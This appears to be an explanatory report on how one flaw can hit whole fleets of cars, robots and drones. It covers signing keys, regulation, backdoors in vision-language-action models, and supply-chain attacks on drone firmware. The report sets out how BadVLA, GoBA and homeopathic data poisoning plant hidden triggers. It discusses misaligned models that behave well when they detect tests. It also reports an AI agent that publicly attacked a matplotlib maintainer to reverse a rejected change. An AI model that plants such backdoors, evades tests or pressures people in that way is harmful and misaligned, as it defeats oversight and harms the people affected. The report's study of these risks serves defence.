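| The image repository's Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp keys, and the Director's online keys | Install malware on any car in the fleet |
| Enough Root keys for both servers | Install malware on any car, and replace the other keys so that the maker cannot send a repair |

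The Director's online keys are the easiest of these to steal, and they may be enough to stop a fleet. An attacker would also need keys kept in a safe to redirect the fleet. Uptane therefore protects a fleet much better from being redirected than from being stopped.

One stolen account may defeat the separation if the same few administrators run both servers, or if staff sign whatever the build system produces without checking it. Uptane also covers only software images. It would have blocked a forged package of the kind that Unitree's robots accept, but it would not have stopped the commands that disabled Viasat's modems or the requests that DJI's servers let through.

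### Old keys in machines that last for decades

An attacker who factors an RSA public key can compute the private signing key instead of stealing it. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number with the company's AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes. The computation ran on idle graphics chips (GPUs) and set the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis judged that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys.

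This seems right. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. A large technology company or a government could do that much work. A 2048-bit number takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one, and Ivezic considers it still out of reach for any non-quantum computer.

An attacker can also forge some RSA signatures without factoring the key. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes a team that did this for 1024-bit keys over five months, using 1,380 core-years of computing (the work of one processor core for 1,380 years). The attack works only on signatures without padding, and most real systems use padding. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind reduced the computing needed to forge such signatures and to factor keys, according to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents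 Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that the saving in computing costs is a factor of 3.5 but that one forgery takes four billion queries, presumably to a device that holds the signing key. At 1,000 queries a second, this would take 46 days, and a company that signs a few updates a month ought to notice. Factoring is the greater danger to update keys because the attacker needs only the public key, which is in every machine.

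Longer RSA keys may not be a lasting answer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes no immediate threat to the public, but it doesn't name the affected schemes, so a carmaker can't tell from it whether its own signatures are affected. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers too. NIST (2026), which publishes those standards, remains confident in them and advises organisations to move their most critical systems first.

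Separate results from Anthropic describe an attack on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum signature standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA, because it would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks. However, the group expects the attack to improve and recommends systems in which operators can quickly replace one scheme with another. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that America's National Security Agency also wants national security systems to have this ability.

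Makers often store the public key that secure boot relies on, or its fingerprint, in permanent memory so that an intruder can't replace it. This works well while the key is strong, but it also prevents the maker from replacing the key if it becomes weak. The National Security Agency has warned that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

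An industrial robot or a tractor can easily work for 20 years. One from 2012 might have a 1024-bit key, which American federal guidance tolerated for signatures until the end of 2013. It is unclear how many such machines remain in use and accept remote updates. If a whole model line shares the key, an attacker has to factor it only once. If that cost $5 million and the maker had sold 500,000 machines, the attacker would spend $10 per machine. The attacker could then sign a forged update, but would still need a way to deliver it.

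The maker may be able to use the old key one last time, to send an update that adds a second check with a stronger key. This works if the permanent key is used to check only the first program that runs at startup, and later programs can run their own checks. The device also needs spare storage, since an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for 2048-bit RSA. The maker has to send the update before anyone breaks the old key, because an attacker who had broken it could send the same kind of update and install their own key.

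If the hardware cannot support a second check, the remaining options are worse. The owner can switch off remote updates and have technicians install them by cable, replace the control computer, or retire the machine early. Replacement may be tolerable for a fleet of cheap delivery robots, but it could stop production for weeks at a factory with several hundred robot arms, so the factory's owner will be tempted to wait.

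### A valid signature on a bad update

A signature proves who approved an update but doesn't prove that the update is safe. CrowdStrike and Stellantis each sent out their own faulty updates, and no signature check would have stopped either one. Nor would a check stop a harmful update signed by a dishonest employee who has the authority to sign. A developer can also unknowingly sign an AI model that contains a backdoor.

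Signatures give somewhat more assurance if companies require one from the team that tested the update as well as one from the team that wrote it. A bad update would then get through only if both teams made a mistake or an attacker fooled both. But CrowdStrike's tests shared a blind spot, so a signature for each test would have added nothing. The second signer has to look for different faults with different methods, which takes more work than adding another key.

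### What the law requires

UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of their updates, and to protect the delivery process against reasonably foreseeable tampering. They must also identify which vehicles an update is for and confirm that it is compatible with the other software in those vehicles. The regulation does not prescribe Uptane, a signature scheme or a key length. This lets carmakers change schemes without waiting for a new regulation, but it leaves the approval authority to decide whether an old key is still secure enough.

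The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products that connect to a network, including robot vacuums and factory robots. It exempts cars that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules and products made exclusively for defence. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, when makers will have to protect programs, commands and configuration against unauthorised changes, distribute updates securely and provide security updates without delay. The Act also covers a maker's remote servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions, so it would probably cover a flaw like the one in DJI's service.

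Neither law directly addresses many machines failing at once, limits how many machines may receive an update at the same time, or requires makers to start with a small group. Regulation No. 156 concerns whether an update is safe for a type of vehicle, not what happens when many cars stop together, as in Wuhan. UN Regulation No. 155, its companion on cybersecurity, comes a little closer because it lists attacks through a carmaker's servers among the threats to assess.

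The Cyber Resilience Act may even make simultaneous failure slightly more likely, because it requires security updates to install automatically by default where practical, although users can postpone them or opt out. Automatic installation helps with devices such as robot vacuums, whose owners might never think to update them, and it would shorten the time that flaws like those in the Unitree robots stay unpatched. But more machines will also install a bad release before anyone notices the problem.

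Since September 2026 the Act has also required makers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. Its preamble gives malicious code in a maker's update channel as an example of such an incident. The warning could help other companies that use the same supplier, but it would come too late for most of the machines if an attack spread as fast as CrowdStrike's file.

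## Robots that share one AI model

Developers train a VLA model once and copy it to every robot that will use it. If the model has learned something wrong, every copy has the same fault, even when the update channel is secure. In 2026 Waymo had to repair one dangerous flaw in more than 3,800 robotaxis. Laboratory experiments have also shown that an attacker can plant a hidden flaw in a VLA model that still does well in ordinary tests.

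### Why copies make the same mistakes

A VLA model usually starts as a vision-language model, which has learned to connect pictures with text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often while a person steers it. OpenVLA, an open model popular with researchers, is built around a language model with seven billion weights and was trained on 970,000 demonstrations (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025, *BadVLA*).

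The finished model works as a mathematical function:

action = f(image, instruction)

For a typical robot arm, the action is seven numbers. Three set how far the hand moves, three set how far it turns, and one opens or closes the gripper. The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. The weights determine which action the model chooses for a given picture and instruction, so two robots with the same weights, picture and instruction will do the same thing, right or wrong. Some vision-language-action (VLA) models start each movement from random noise, so robots running copies of the same model don't move identically, but they still tend to make the same kinds of mistake.

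Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 robots whose shared model mistakes glossy black parcels for empty shelf space. Each robot handles 500 parcels a day, and one parcel in 10,000 is glossy black. The fleet makes about 50 mistakes a day, scattered around the building, and the operator may well attribute them to chance. If a big customer then changes its packaging so that one parcel in ten is glossy black, the fleet will make 50,000 mistakes a day without any change to its software.

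Copies of the same model can run in very different robots. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 models, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. Robots from two makers could therefore share a blind spot even if they look nothing alike, and models from rival developers may share some blind spots too. Feng and colleagues add that a vision model that is harmless in a program that only labels pictures can become dangerous once motors act on its output.

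### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall addressed a fault in the fifth-generation automated driving system that its vehicles shared. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), doesn't specify whether the fault was in a learned model or in rules that engineers wrote. The distinction makes little difference for the fleet, since every copy of the system had the fault.

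On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes under construction. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided on a recall.

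The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The filing gives dates for 13 incidents, or about one for every 300 cars, though it mentions others. Most of the fleet had presumably not yet encountered roadworks that triggered the defect. Twelve of the 13 incidents fell on two days. Worn parts would have failed on scattered dates, but this clustering is expected if copies of the same software encountered similar roadworks at the same time.

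Sharing the software also made the cars easy to fix. Waymo began sending out the corrected version on 16 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. Waymo owns all the cars, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to install the update. But its quickest protection was keeping the cars off freeways, which took a day.

The corrected software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car if it may be in one. This is probably an improvement, but every car would share any mistake in the new software, as with Waymo's new rule for dark junctions.

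One of Waymo's earlier flaws arrived in an update, as the Jeep's did. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes the recall over school buses, which covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, 11 weeks later. In September one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Newer hardware can also have the same flaw as older hardware. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledges a May 2026 recall that covered 3,791 units across the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

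### Training a backdoor into a robot

Waymo's flaws were accidental, but an attacker can also train a model to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. BadVLA (May 2025) and GoBA (October 2025) tested such backdoors in VLA models under different assumptions about what the attacker controls.

In BadVLA the attacker controls the training, as a cloud company might if a robot maker paid it to train a model. The attacker proceeds in two stages:

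1. Retrain the part of the model that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal signals. Ordinary pictures must produce nearly the same signals as before.
2. Freeze that part, and train the rest of the model on ordinary demonstrations only.

The rest of the model never learns to handle the strange signals, so when the trigger appears, the arm drifts off course and fails. Before the attack, the signals for the same scene with and without the trigger had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point the same way. The first stage of the attack reduced this to 0.21.

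GoBA requires much less access. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) only added demonstrations to the training data. These paired instructions, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with a different action: the arm picked up the trigger, a box with a toxic warning label, and put it on the right side of the work surface. A model trained on this data learned to do the same whenever the box was in view.

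| | BadVLA | GoBA |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The training process | 10% of the demonstrations in the main tests |
| Models | OpenVLA and SpatialVLA | OpenVLA and π0 |
| Tasks | Simulated picking and placing in LIBERO and SimplerEnv | Simulated picking and placing in LIBERO |
| Trigger | A block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick | A box with a toxic warning label |
| Result with the trigger | OpenVLA completed 0% to 5% of its tasks | π0 completed the attacker's task 97.0% of the time, and OpenVLA 58.4% |
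| Result without the trigger | OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of its tasks, compared with 95% to 98% for clean models | Between 0.3 percentage points worse and 5.2 points better than clean models |
| After further training | The backdoor survived | Not tested |

BadVLA stops robots, while GoBA redirects them, which proved harder. With the box in view, OpenVLA failed at its own task about 99% of the time but completed the attacker's task only 58.4% of the time. In most of the other runs, it reached for the box but fumbled, so clumsiness limited the attack more than any resistance did. π0, a more dexterous model, rarely fumbled.

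*BadVLA* tested whether further training would remove a backdoor by retraining models with a backdoor from one set of LIBERO tasks on another set, in all 12 combinations. The attack scores afterwards ranged from 71% to 100%. The score multiplies how much the trigger reduces success by how well the model works without the trigger, relative to a clean model. The retrained model that scored 71% completed 70% of its tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for a clean model. That ratio is already 0.71, so the trigger must still have reduced success to zero. The same calculation gives a success rate with the trigger of zero for nine of the other 11 combinations and at most about 5% for the remaining two. A robot maker that buys a model with a backdoor and adapts it to its own tasks may therefore keep the backdoor without knowing it, though retraining on a large amount of real-world data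 might be more likely to remove it.

A GoBA attacker also needs little data. In a separate test, 2% of the demonstrations were poisoned, or one for every 50 genuine ones, and the robot still completed the attacker's task 66.5% of the time. At 1%, only half of the tasks had a malicious demonstration, and the backdoor worked only in those tasks. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tried to filter out the malicious demonstrations by checking where the arm ended up. The filter worked perfectly when the arm put something in the wrong place, but it failed when the arm put the wrong object in the right place.

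### What the tests leave unproved about fleets

Both sets of experiments took place in simulation, where lighting and camera angles are easy to control. *State Backdoor* (2026) argues that object triggers are often unreliable in practice, because lighting, viewpoint and background change how they look. Even in simulation, GoBA's success rate dropped from 62% to 27% when the scene contained two extra copies of a trigger object. However, *AttackVLA* (2025) reports high success rates for a backdoor that makes a real robot arm carry out a long sequence of actions the attacker chose.

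A red mug can trigger an attack on one laboratory arm, but it affects only the robots that can see it, and an attacker can't put a mug in front of 10,000 robots at once. To reach a whole fleet, the attacker would need a trigger that every robot encounters, such as a date, a logo on common packaging or a word in the instructions. A word may be the most practical. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors, includes an attack that makes a robot open its gripper when the instruction contains "carefully" and a red dot appears in the image. If a trigger needed only the word, whoever controlled the server that sends robots their tasks could set off the attack across the whole fleet with one message.

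It is also unclear how much of a commercial model's training data an attacker would need to poison. Two percent of OpenVLA's 970,000 demonstrations would be 19,400, which is a lot to record by hand and add unnoticed. If one or two poisoned demonstrations per task are enough, the attack is much easier. Factory robots often have separate limits on speed and force, which might prevent some of the damage.

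Security researchers have rarely studied fleets. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces attacks on a robot controlled by a language model from the point of entry to the physical harm, but it covers only a single robot and excludes poisoned training data.

Detection has improved since BadVLA and GoBA. The detector in *TMT* learns what a model's internal signals look like during normal work and raises an alarm when they deviate. On tasks it had not seen, it detected 100% of BadVLA's triggered runs and 83% of GoBA's, with false alarms in 0.57% and 8.57% of normal runs, respectively. For 1,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day, the higher rate would mean about 8,600 false alarms a day, too many for people to check. On a physical robot arm, the detector caught every triggered run with no false alarms, but that test covered only four tasks.

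In the study, retraining models to ignore the trigger also repaired them, raising their success rate with the trigger present to between 92% and 96%. But this retraining needs pictures of the same scenes with and without the trigger, so the defender must find the trigger first. In a fleet, that may only happen after an incident.

### Flaws that arrive before the robot maker is involved

Few robot makers train a model from scratch. They usually take a base model from another company, add public demonstrations, and then train it on their own robots' tasks. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, describes how a backdoor in a base model can influence the components built on it and lead to unsafe movements. BadVLA's results after retraining are part of the evidence for this. If several robot makers build on the same base model, a flaw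 in it could reach all of their fleets, even if those fleets seem unrelated.

Anyone who publishes a dataset of demonstrations, or is hired to record them, could carry out GoBA's attack. A robot maker might protect itself by training a small test model on a new dataset and checking how it behaves, but this may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can seem harmless by itself but create a backdoor once someone adds clean data.

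In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

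Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training can link the German to either one. It tends to link the German to the task, so the German doesn't appear when someone asks about other things. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, which makes the name a better explanation for the German.

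They also found this effect with a more worrying trait. They trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked for cheating. Training on this data alone left the rate of harmful answers at about 7%. When they mixed in clean examples, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating instruction but did not change under a normal one, so a developer who tested only with normal instructions would have missed the increase.

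Most of these experiments used small language models, and none used a robot. The experiment closest to robot vision trained a program that reads handwritten digits to label any digit with a white patch as a 7. Adding 9,000 clean images to the training data raised the program's error rate on patched digits other than 7 from 10% to 61%. A robot maker does something similar when it mixes a bought dataset with its own clean demonstrations, so testing the bought data separately may be falsely reassuring, and the finished model needs its own tests.

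Screening the examples individually may not be enough either. A screen for German would have passed all 5,000 number lists, because none contained any. An attacker might also be able to use a language model to write harmful examples and revise them until they passed. This method would not work directly on demonstrations, because recordings of a robot arm are not text, but it could affect the language model that a VLA model is built on.

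### Telling an error from a backdoor or a misaligned model

Suppose 200 warehouse robots that share one model all drop their loads at the same time. A video of the incident would not show whether the model made an ordinary error, someone triggered a backdoor, or the model was misaligned and had behaved well only until conditions changed.

| | Honest error | Planted backdoor | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
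| Timing | When the robots meet a situation that the model handles badly | When someone supplies the trigger, or on a date set in advance | When the model judges that acting will serve its own aims |
| Why many robots act together | They meet the same situation | They receive the same trigger | Copies in similar circumstances reach the same judgement |
| Detection before it happens | Tests of many realistic situations | Tests that happen to include the trigger, or monitoring of internal signals | Unreliable if the model can recognise a test |

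Investigators could start by running the camera recordings through the model again. If low sun through a new skylight caused the model to make an error, the replay should reproduce the drop, and so should low sun in another building. The replay should also reproduce a drop caused by a backdoor, but that drop would depend on an irrelevant detail, such as a sticker on a crate. Accidental errors can depend on irrelevant details too, so the best evidence of intent would be training data in which someone paired the sticker with a dropped load.

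The type of failure is also a clue to whether it was deliberate. BadVLA's arms start normally and then gradually drift, which looks a lot like ordinary clumsiness. GoBA's arms competently do the wrong task, which would be much more suspicious. If that task benefited somebody, it could also point to a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

A misaligned model would be the hardest to catch in advance. Nobody would have chosen the trigger, so there would be no planted object, such as a sticker, to find and no outsider who knew about it. The copies could act together without communicating, since the same weights tend to produce the same decision in the same circumstances. After an incident, replaying exactly the same inputs would reproduce the behaviour, but the model might behave well in a new test if it detected that the situation was artificial.

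The evidence for this comes from language models that act as software agents, and there is no known case in a robot. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke harmful behaviour in leading models from six developers. It also describes a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib, who had rejected its code change, to get the decision reversed.

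The categories can overlap. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a trigger brought out misaligned behaviour, as a backdoor would. But developers use this cheating instruction in good faith, because openly asking for bad behaviour during training is meant to keep it out of normal use. A company could therefore accidentally give its own model something like a backdoor.

Misalignment is more likely to come from the general-purpose models that increasingly plan what robots do than from models that only turn images into small movements. These simpler models probably have no goals beyond their task and no way to detect whether they are being tested.

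### How well general-purpose models control robots

Many humanoid robots use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). A reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns the plan into movements. Robots in a fleet share both models. A flaw in the VLA model is likely to spoil a movement, while a flaw in the reasoning model could make the fleet carry out the wrong task even if every movement is correct.

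Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model so far on 10 November 2026. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, humanoid robots on active production lines in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. A reasoning model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how fast the robots worked. At that rate, a robot that made 500 attempts a day would fail 20 times, which is probably too often for a factory to run it without someone nearby to help.

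Google DeepMind released a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. The company's general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robot reasoning model. The few prompts that still work on one robot would probably work on every other robot with the same model.

General language models can also plan a robot's task and write code to carry it out. Nagaraja and colleagues cite systems in which a language model controls a drone or helps coordinate a swarm. An attacker who wants to redirect robots of several makes may therefore be able to use a general model for some of the machine-specific work.

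## Software updates in military drone fleets

Military drones share software much as cars and factory robots do, but many are offline most of the time. A drone may get its last update from a laptop in a workshop and never contact its maker again, which makes its software hard for anyone to change, including its owner. Intruders have instead broken into the servers that supply workshops and armies, in Russia in July 2025 and in Germany in autumn 2026. There is no public evidence that malicious code reached a drone in either case.

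### How a drone gets new software

The simplest way to update a military drone is to connect it to a computer by cable. Russian forces use large numbers of DJI drones, which are Chinese quadcopters made for filming, after technicians have installed custom firmware called "1001" on them. The firmware removes DJI's limits on height and distance, lets the drone fly without GPS and stops it from broadcasting its identity. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front writes the firmware and had supplied special laptops, known as terminals, to more than 400 service centres by August 2024. The terminals apparently download new versions from the group's servers, and a technician installs them on each drone.

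The firmware reached version 53 about two years after its launch, or roughly one new version every two weeks if the group skipped no numbers. Near Ukraine's eastern front, drone operators modify, repair and update their equipment daily, according to Newswav's *Musk blocking Russia's drones from using Starlink*.

IBM and the German drone maker STARK have built a system that delivers software updates to drones through the servers of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. According to UNN's *German drones for Ukraine to receive "express updates" directly on the battlefield*, troops could install software for a particular mission just before launch, without USB sticks or other media that might carry malware. They could also update drones after long storage, although older ones may need new hardware too. Ukraine already uses STARK's drones, but it is unclear whether the system can work fully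 outside the German military network.

A drone in flight mostly receives commands and corrections by radio. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, describes some drones that carry ordinary SIM cards, so that an operator can steer them or correct their target over a mobile network. These links are poorly suited to firmware updates in flight, because the drone would usually have to restart to run the new version, which is dangerous in the air, and jamming could interrupt the download. There seems to be no public example of an army replacing a drone's firmware in flight.

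Updates can also add abilities that a drone lacked when the army bought it. In July 2026 Auterion, a defence software company, began delivering 50,000 Shrike attack drones equipped with its Skynode S computer to Ukraine (Auterion, 2026). The computer can already guide a drone to a moving target if jamming cuts the radio link. Auterion says that a later software update will let the same drones operate as a swarm, with no new hardware.

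### What drones from different makers share

Drones from different makers can share anything from an autopilot to a satellite link. The failures in this table are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Shared component | Example | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, which keeps the drone stable and on course | PX4 and ArduPilot | Make drones unstable or stop them from taking off |
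| Add-on autonomy kit | TFL-1 and Skynode S | Make drones miss on their final approach |
| Targeting model | Small image-recognition models | Make drones overlook the same kind of target |
| Radio or satellite link | Starlink | Cut crews off from distant drones |
| Chip | The small processors in autonomy kits | Cause the same hardware fault in several makers' drones |
| Command software | Ukraine's Delta system | Give many crews missing or false target information |

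PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots, so any maker can copy and modify them. Auterion, whose founder Lorenz Meier created PX4, describes it as widely used in both commercial and military drones. A bug in PX4 could be in many makers' products, but no single server would normally send the bug to all of them at once, and no single server could send them all the repair.

An autonomy kit used by many drone makers concentrates more of the risk in one company. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1 module for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. The pilot flies most of the way, and the module's AI takes over for the last 500 metres. The module was in drones from more than a dozen major makers in July 2025 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*, 2025), and the company's modules were in drones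 from dozens of makers by February 2026 (Tech.eu, *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine*, 2026).

If a new version of TFL-1 tracked targets badly, drones from every maker that installed it could start to miss at the same stage of flight. Because the drones would have different frames, motors and radios, each maker might first look for the fault in its own product.

Crews at the front could also struggle to notice the fault. CSIS, an American think tank, estimates in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. Suppose a bad update cuts it from 75% to 60%. A crew that flies ten drones a day would miss with four of them on average, instead of two or three. But a crew with good software would also miss with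 four or more on over a fifth of days, and jamming or bad weather could explain further misses. Across 1,000 flights, misses would rise from about 250 to 400, a far larger increase than chance would produce. To notice it, someone has to collect results from many crews and know which software version each drone had.

Drone makers can share a blind spot even if each trains its own targeting model. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies that train small models on small datasets, so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. Some companies use open-source vision models, and military authorities can select data from the Ministry of Defence's collection for companies to train on. If that data contains few pictures of a certain vehicle under snow, several companies' models may fail to recognise it in winter.

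One supplier can also serve more than one army. The defence publisher Janes reports that most Ukrainian strikes with the Hornet attack drone used AI guidance that the American company Perennial Autonomy developed itself. Janes also reports that a joint American task force agreed in January 2026 to buy the company's Bumblebee V2 drones, which chase hostile drones. Janes does not say whether the two drones share code, but a small company would have good reason to reuse it.

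A shared link can stop working without any update. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet network. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, but was unlikely to end those attacks. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, and in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, the drone commander Yurii Fedorenko warns that without a replacement, many strike crews could at some point lose their effectiveness.

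Drones that have nothing else in common can share command software. Ukraine's military increasingly requires drones to send what they see to shared systems such as Delta, which gives commanders a live picture of the battlefield. The American maker Skydio has also linked its drones to Delta. In 2022, Ukraine accused Russian hackers of targeting Delta with malware meant to steal information. A false target in such a system could mislead crews flying any type of drone, although each crew would still have a chance to notice the mistake.

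### The attack on the "1001" servers

Russian Hackers for the Front, the victim of the July 2025 attack, was the first to report it. The developers announced on Telegram that unknown intruders had broken into the servers that distribute their firmware, displayed false messages on the terminals and then switched the servers off. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* and Shakirov rely largely on that announcement. The developers told service centres to disconnect their terminals as a precaution, which halted the installation of the firmware.

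Drones that already had the firmware could presumably keep flying, because they did not need the servers, but the attack interrupted the supply of converted drones. The developers claimed 100,000 conversions by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov calculates from these figures that each day of interruption would delay about 500 to 560 drones. The analyst Sam Bendett has questioned the developers' totals, which outsiders can't verify. For comparison, Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month, or over 6,500 a day, though most of those were probably cheaper machines that fly only once.

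It is also unclear how long the interruption lasted. The Record wrote in a later story that the breach had disabled the systems "briefly", which suggests a fairly small military effect. Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, and he named a Ukrainian intelligence agency only as a reasonable guess.

Whether the intruders changed the firmware matters more. The developers first called the risk of this extremely low, then reported that they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check was done by the group whose security had failed, and the intruders could have been inside for longer than a week. However, intruders who had secretly planted a backdoor in thousands of drones would have had little reason to reveal themselves by putting messages on the terminals.

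The group became a single point of failure partly because it kept its firmware secret. It wanted only Russian fighters to have the firmware, so it did not publish it, and every service centre depended on the group for it. Shakirov adds that nobody can remove the firmware from a drone once it is installed. It might therefore be impossible to restore a drone with a malicious version to safe factory firmware.

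In February 2024, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had already announced an attack on another Russian program for modifying DJI equipment (Ukrainska Pravda, *Cyber-attack by Ukrainian Defence Intelligence*, 2024). Shakirov identifies the target as a volunteer project for drone controllers and monitors. The attackers apparently overloaded its servers with traffic, and users could not update their controllers for a time. Both attacks blocked updates, which requires much less access than replacing them.

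### A fake update in Germany

The intruders who attacked Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies reconnaissance drones to Germany and Ukraine, did try to replace an update. 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026) dates the attack to late October 2026. Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of reports in the Financial Times and Der Spiegel, describes how it worked:

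1. The intruders got into the company's internal network.
2. They put a malicious program on its server, disguised as an official update to the software that plans flights for its Vector drones.
3. The fake update spread to servers that belonged to the Bundeswehr and other customers.
4. A check there detected it.

The malware targeted software on the ground, so secure boot on the drones would not have stopped it. An intruder who controls flight-planning software might be able to change a route or see which areas the army is watching. The published accounts do not explain what this malware was meant to do or whether it carried a valid signature.

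Germany temporarily grounded all of its Quantum Systems drones, which Rundschau Online's *Lieferant der Bundeswehr* (2026) calls a precaution. It was a sensible one, but it meant that the intruders stopped a fleet even though their malware apparently never ran on a drone. An army that can't quickly tell which of its machines are uninfected may have to ground them all, so faster checks would make this kind of attack less useful.

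Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* that the company insists there was "no risk". That seems too strong, since the fake update reached its customers' servers. The customers' own check probably stopped it from going further, and a drone that downloaded updates directly from its maker would not have had that check. The authorities had not identified the attackers by mid-November.

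### The pressure for fast, common software

Electronic warfare, which includes jamming radio links and satellite navigation, is the main reason to update military drones often. Molloy interviewed 38 people for her study, including Ukrainian drone operators and manufacturers. In 2023 most FPV drones used radio bands around 868 and 915 megahertz. As jamming spread, makers moved to frequencies between 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and Russia and Ukraine now adapt to each other within weeks. An update can move a drone off a jammed band overnight if its radio can already tune to the new frequencies; otherwise, the crew needs new hardware.

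Common software reduces the work needed for each adaptation. An engineer who finds a way around a new jammer can write one update for every drone with the same kit, whereas 50 makers with their own code would each have to do the work separately. Common software also helps armies that buy from many companies. Ukraine had more than 500 drone makers in 2025, and Molloy describes an industry moving away from a "zoo of drones" towards standard, modular designs.

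Several things can reduce the risk of one update disabling a whole fleet. Jamming can block the link that would carry the update. Fibre-optic drones, which unwind a thin cable behind them as they fly, avoid jamming, so they have less need for new radio software. Secrecy also keeps fleets separate, as with STARK's reliance on a German military network. Ukrainian developers encrypt the AI software on their drones so that Russia can't copy it from wreckage, but this probably also makes it harder for a drone maker to inspect the module it has bought. Sharifi and colleagues point out that when there are many makers and no common standards, security varies a lot between small drones, and some still send video unencrypted.

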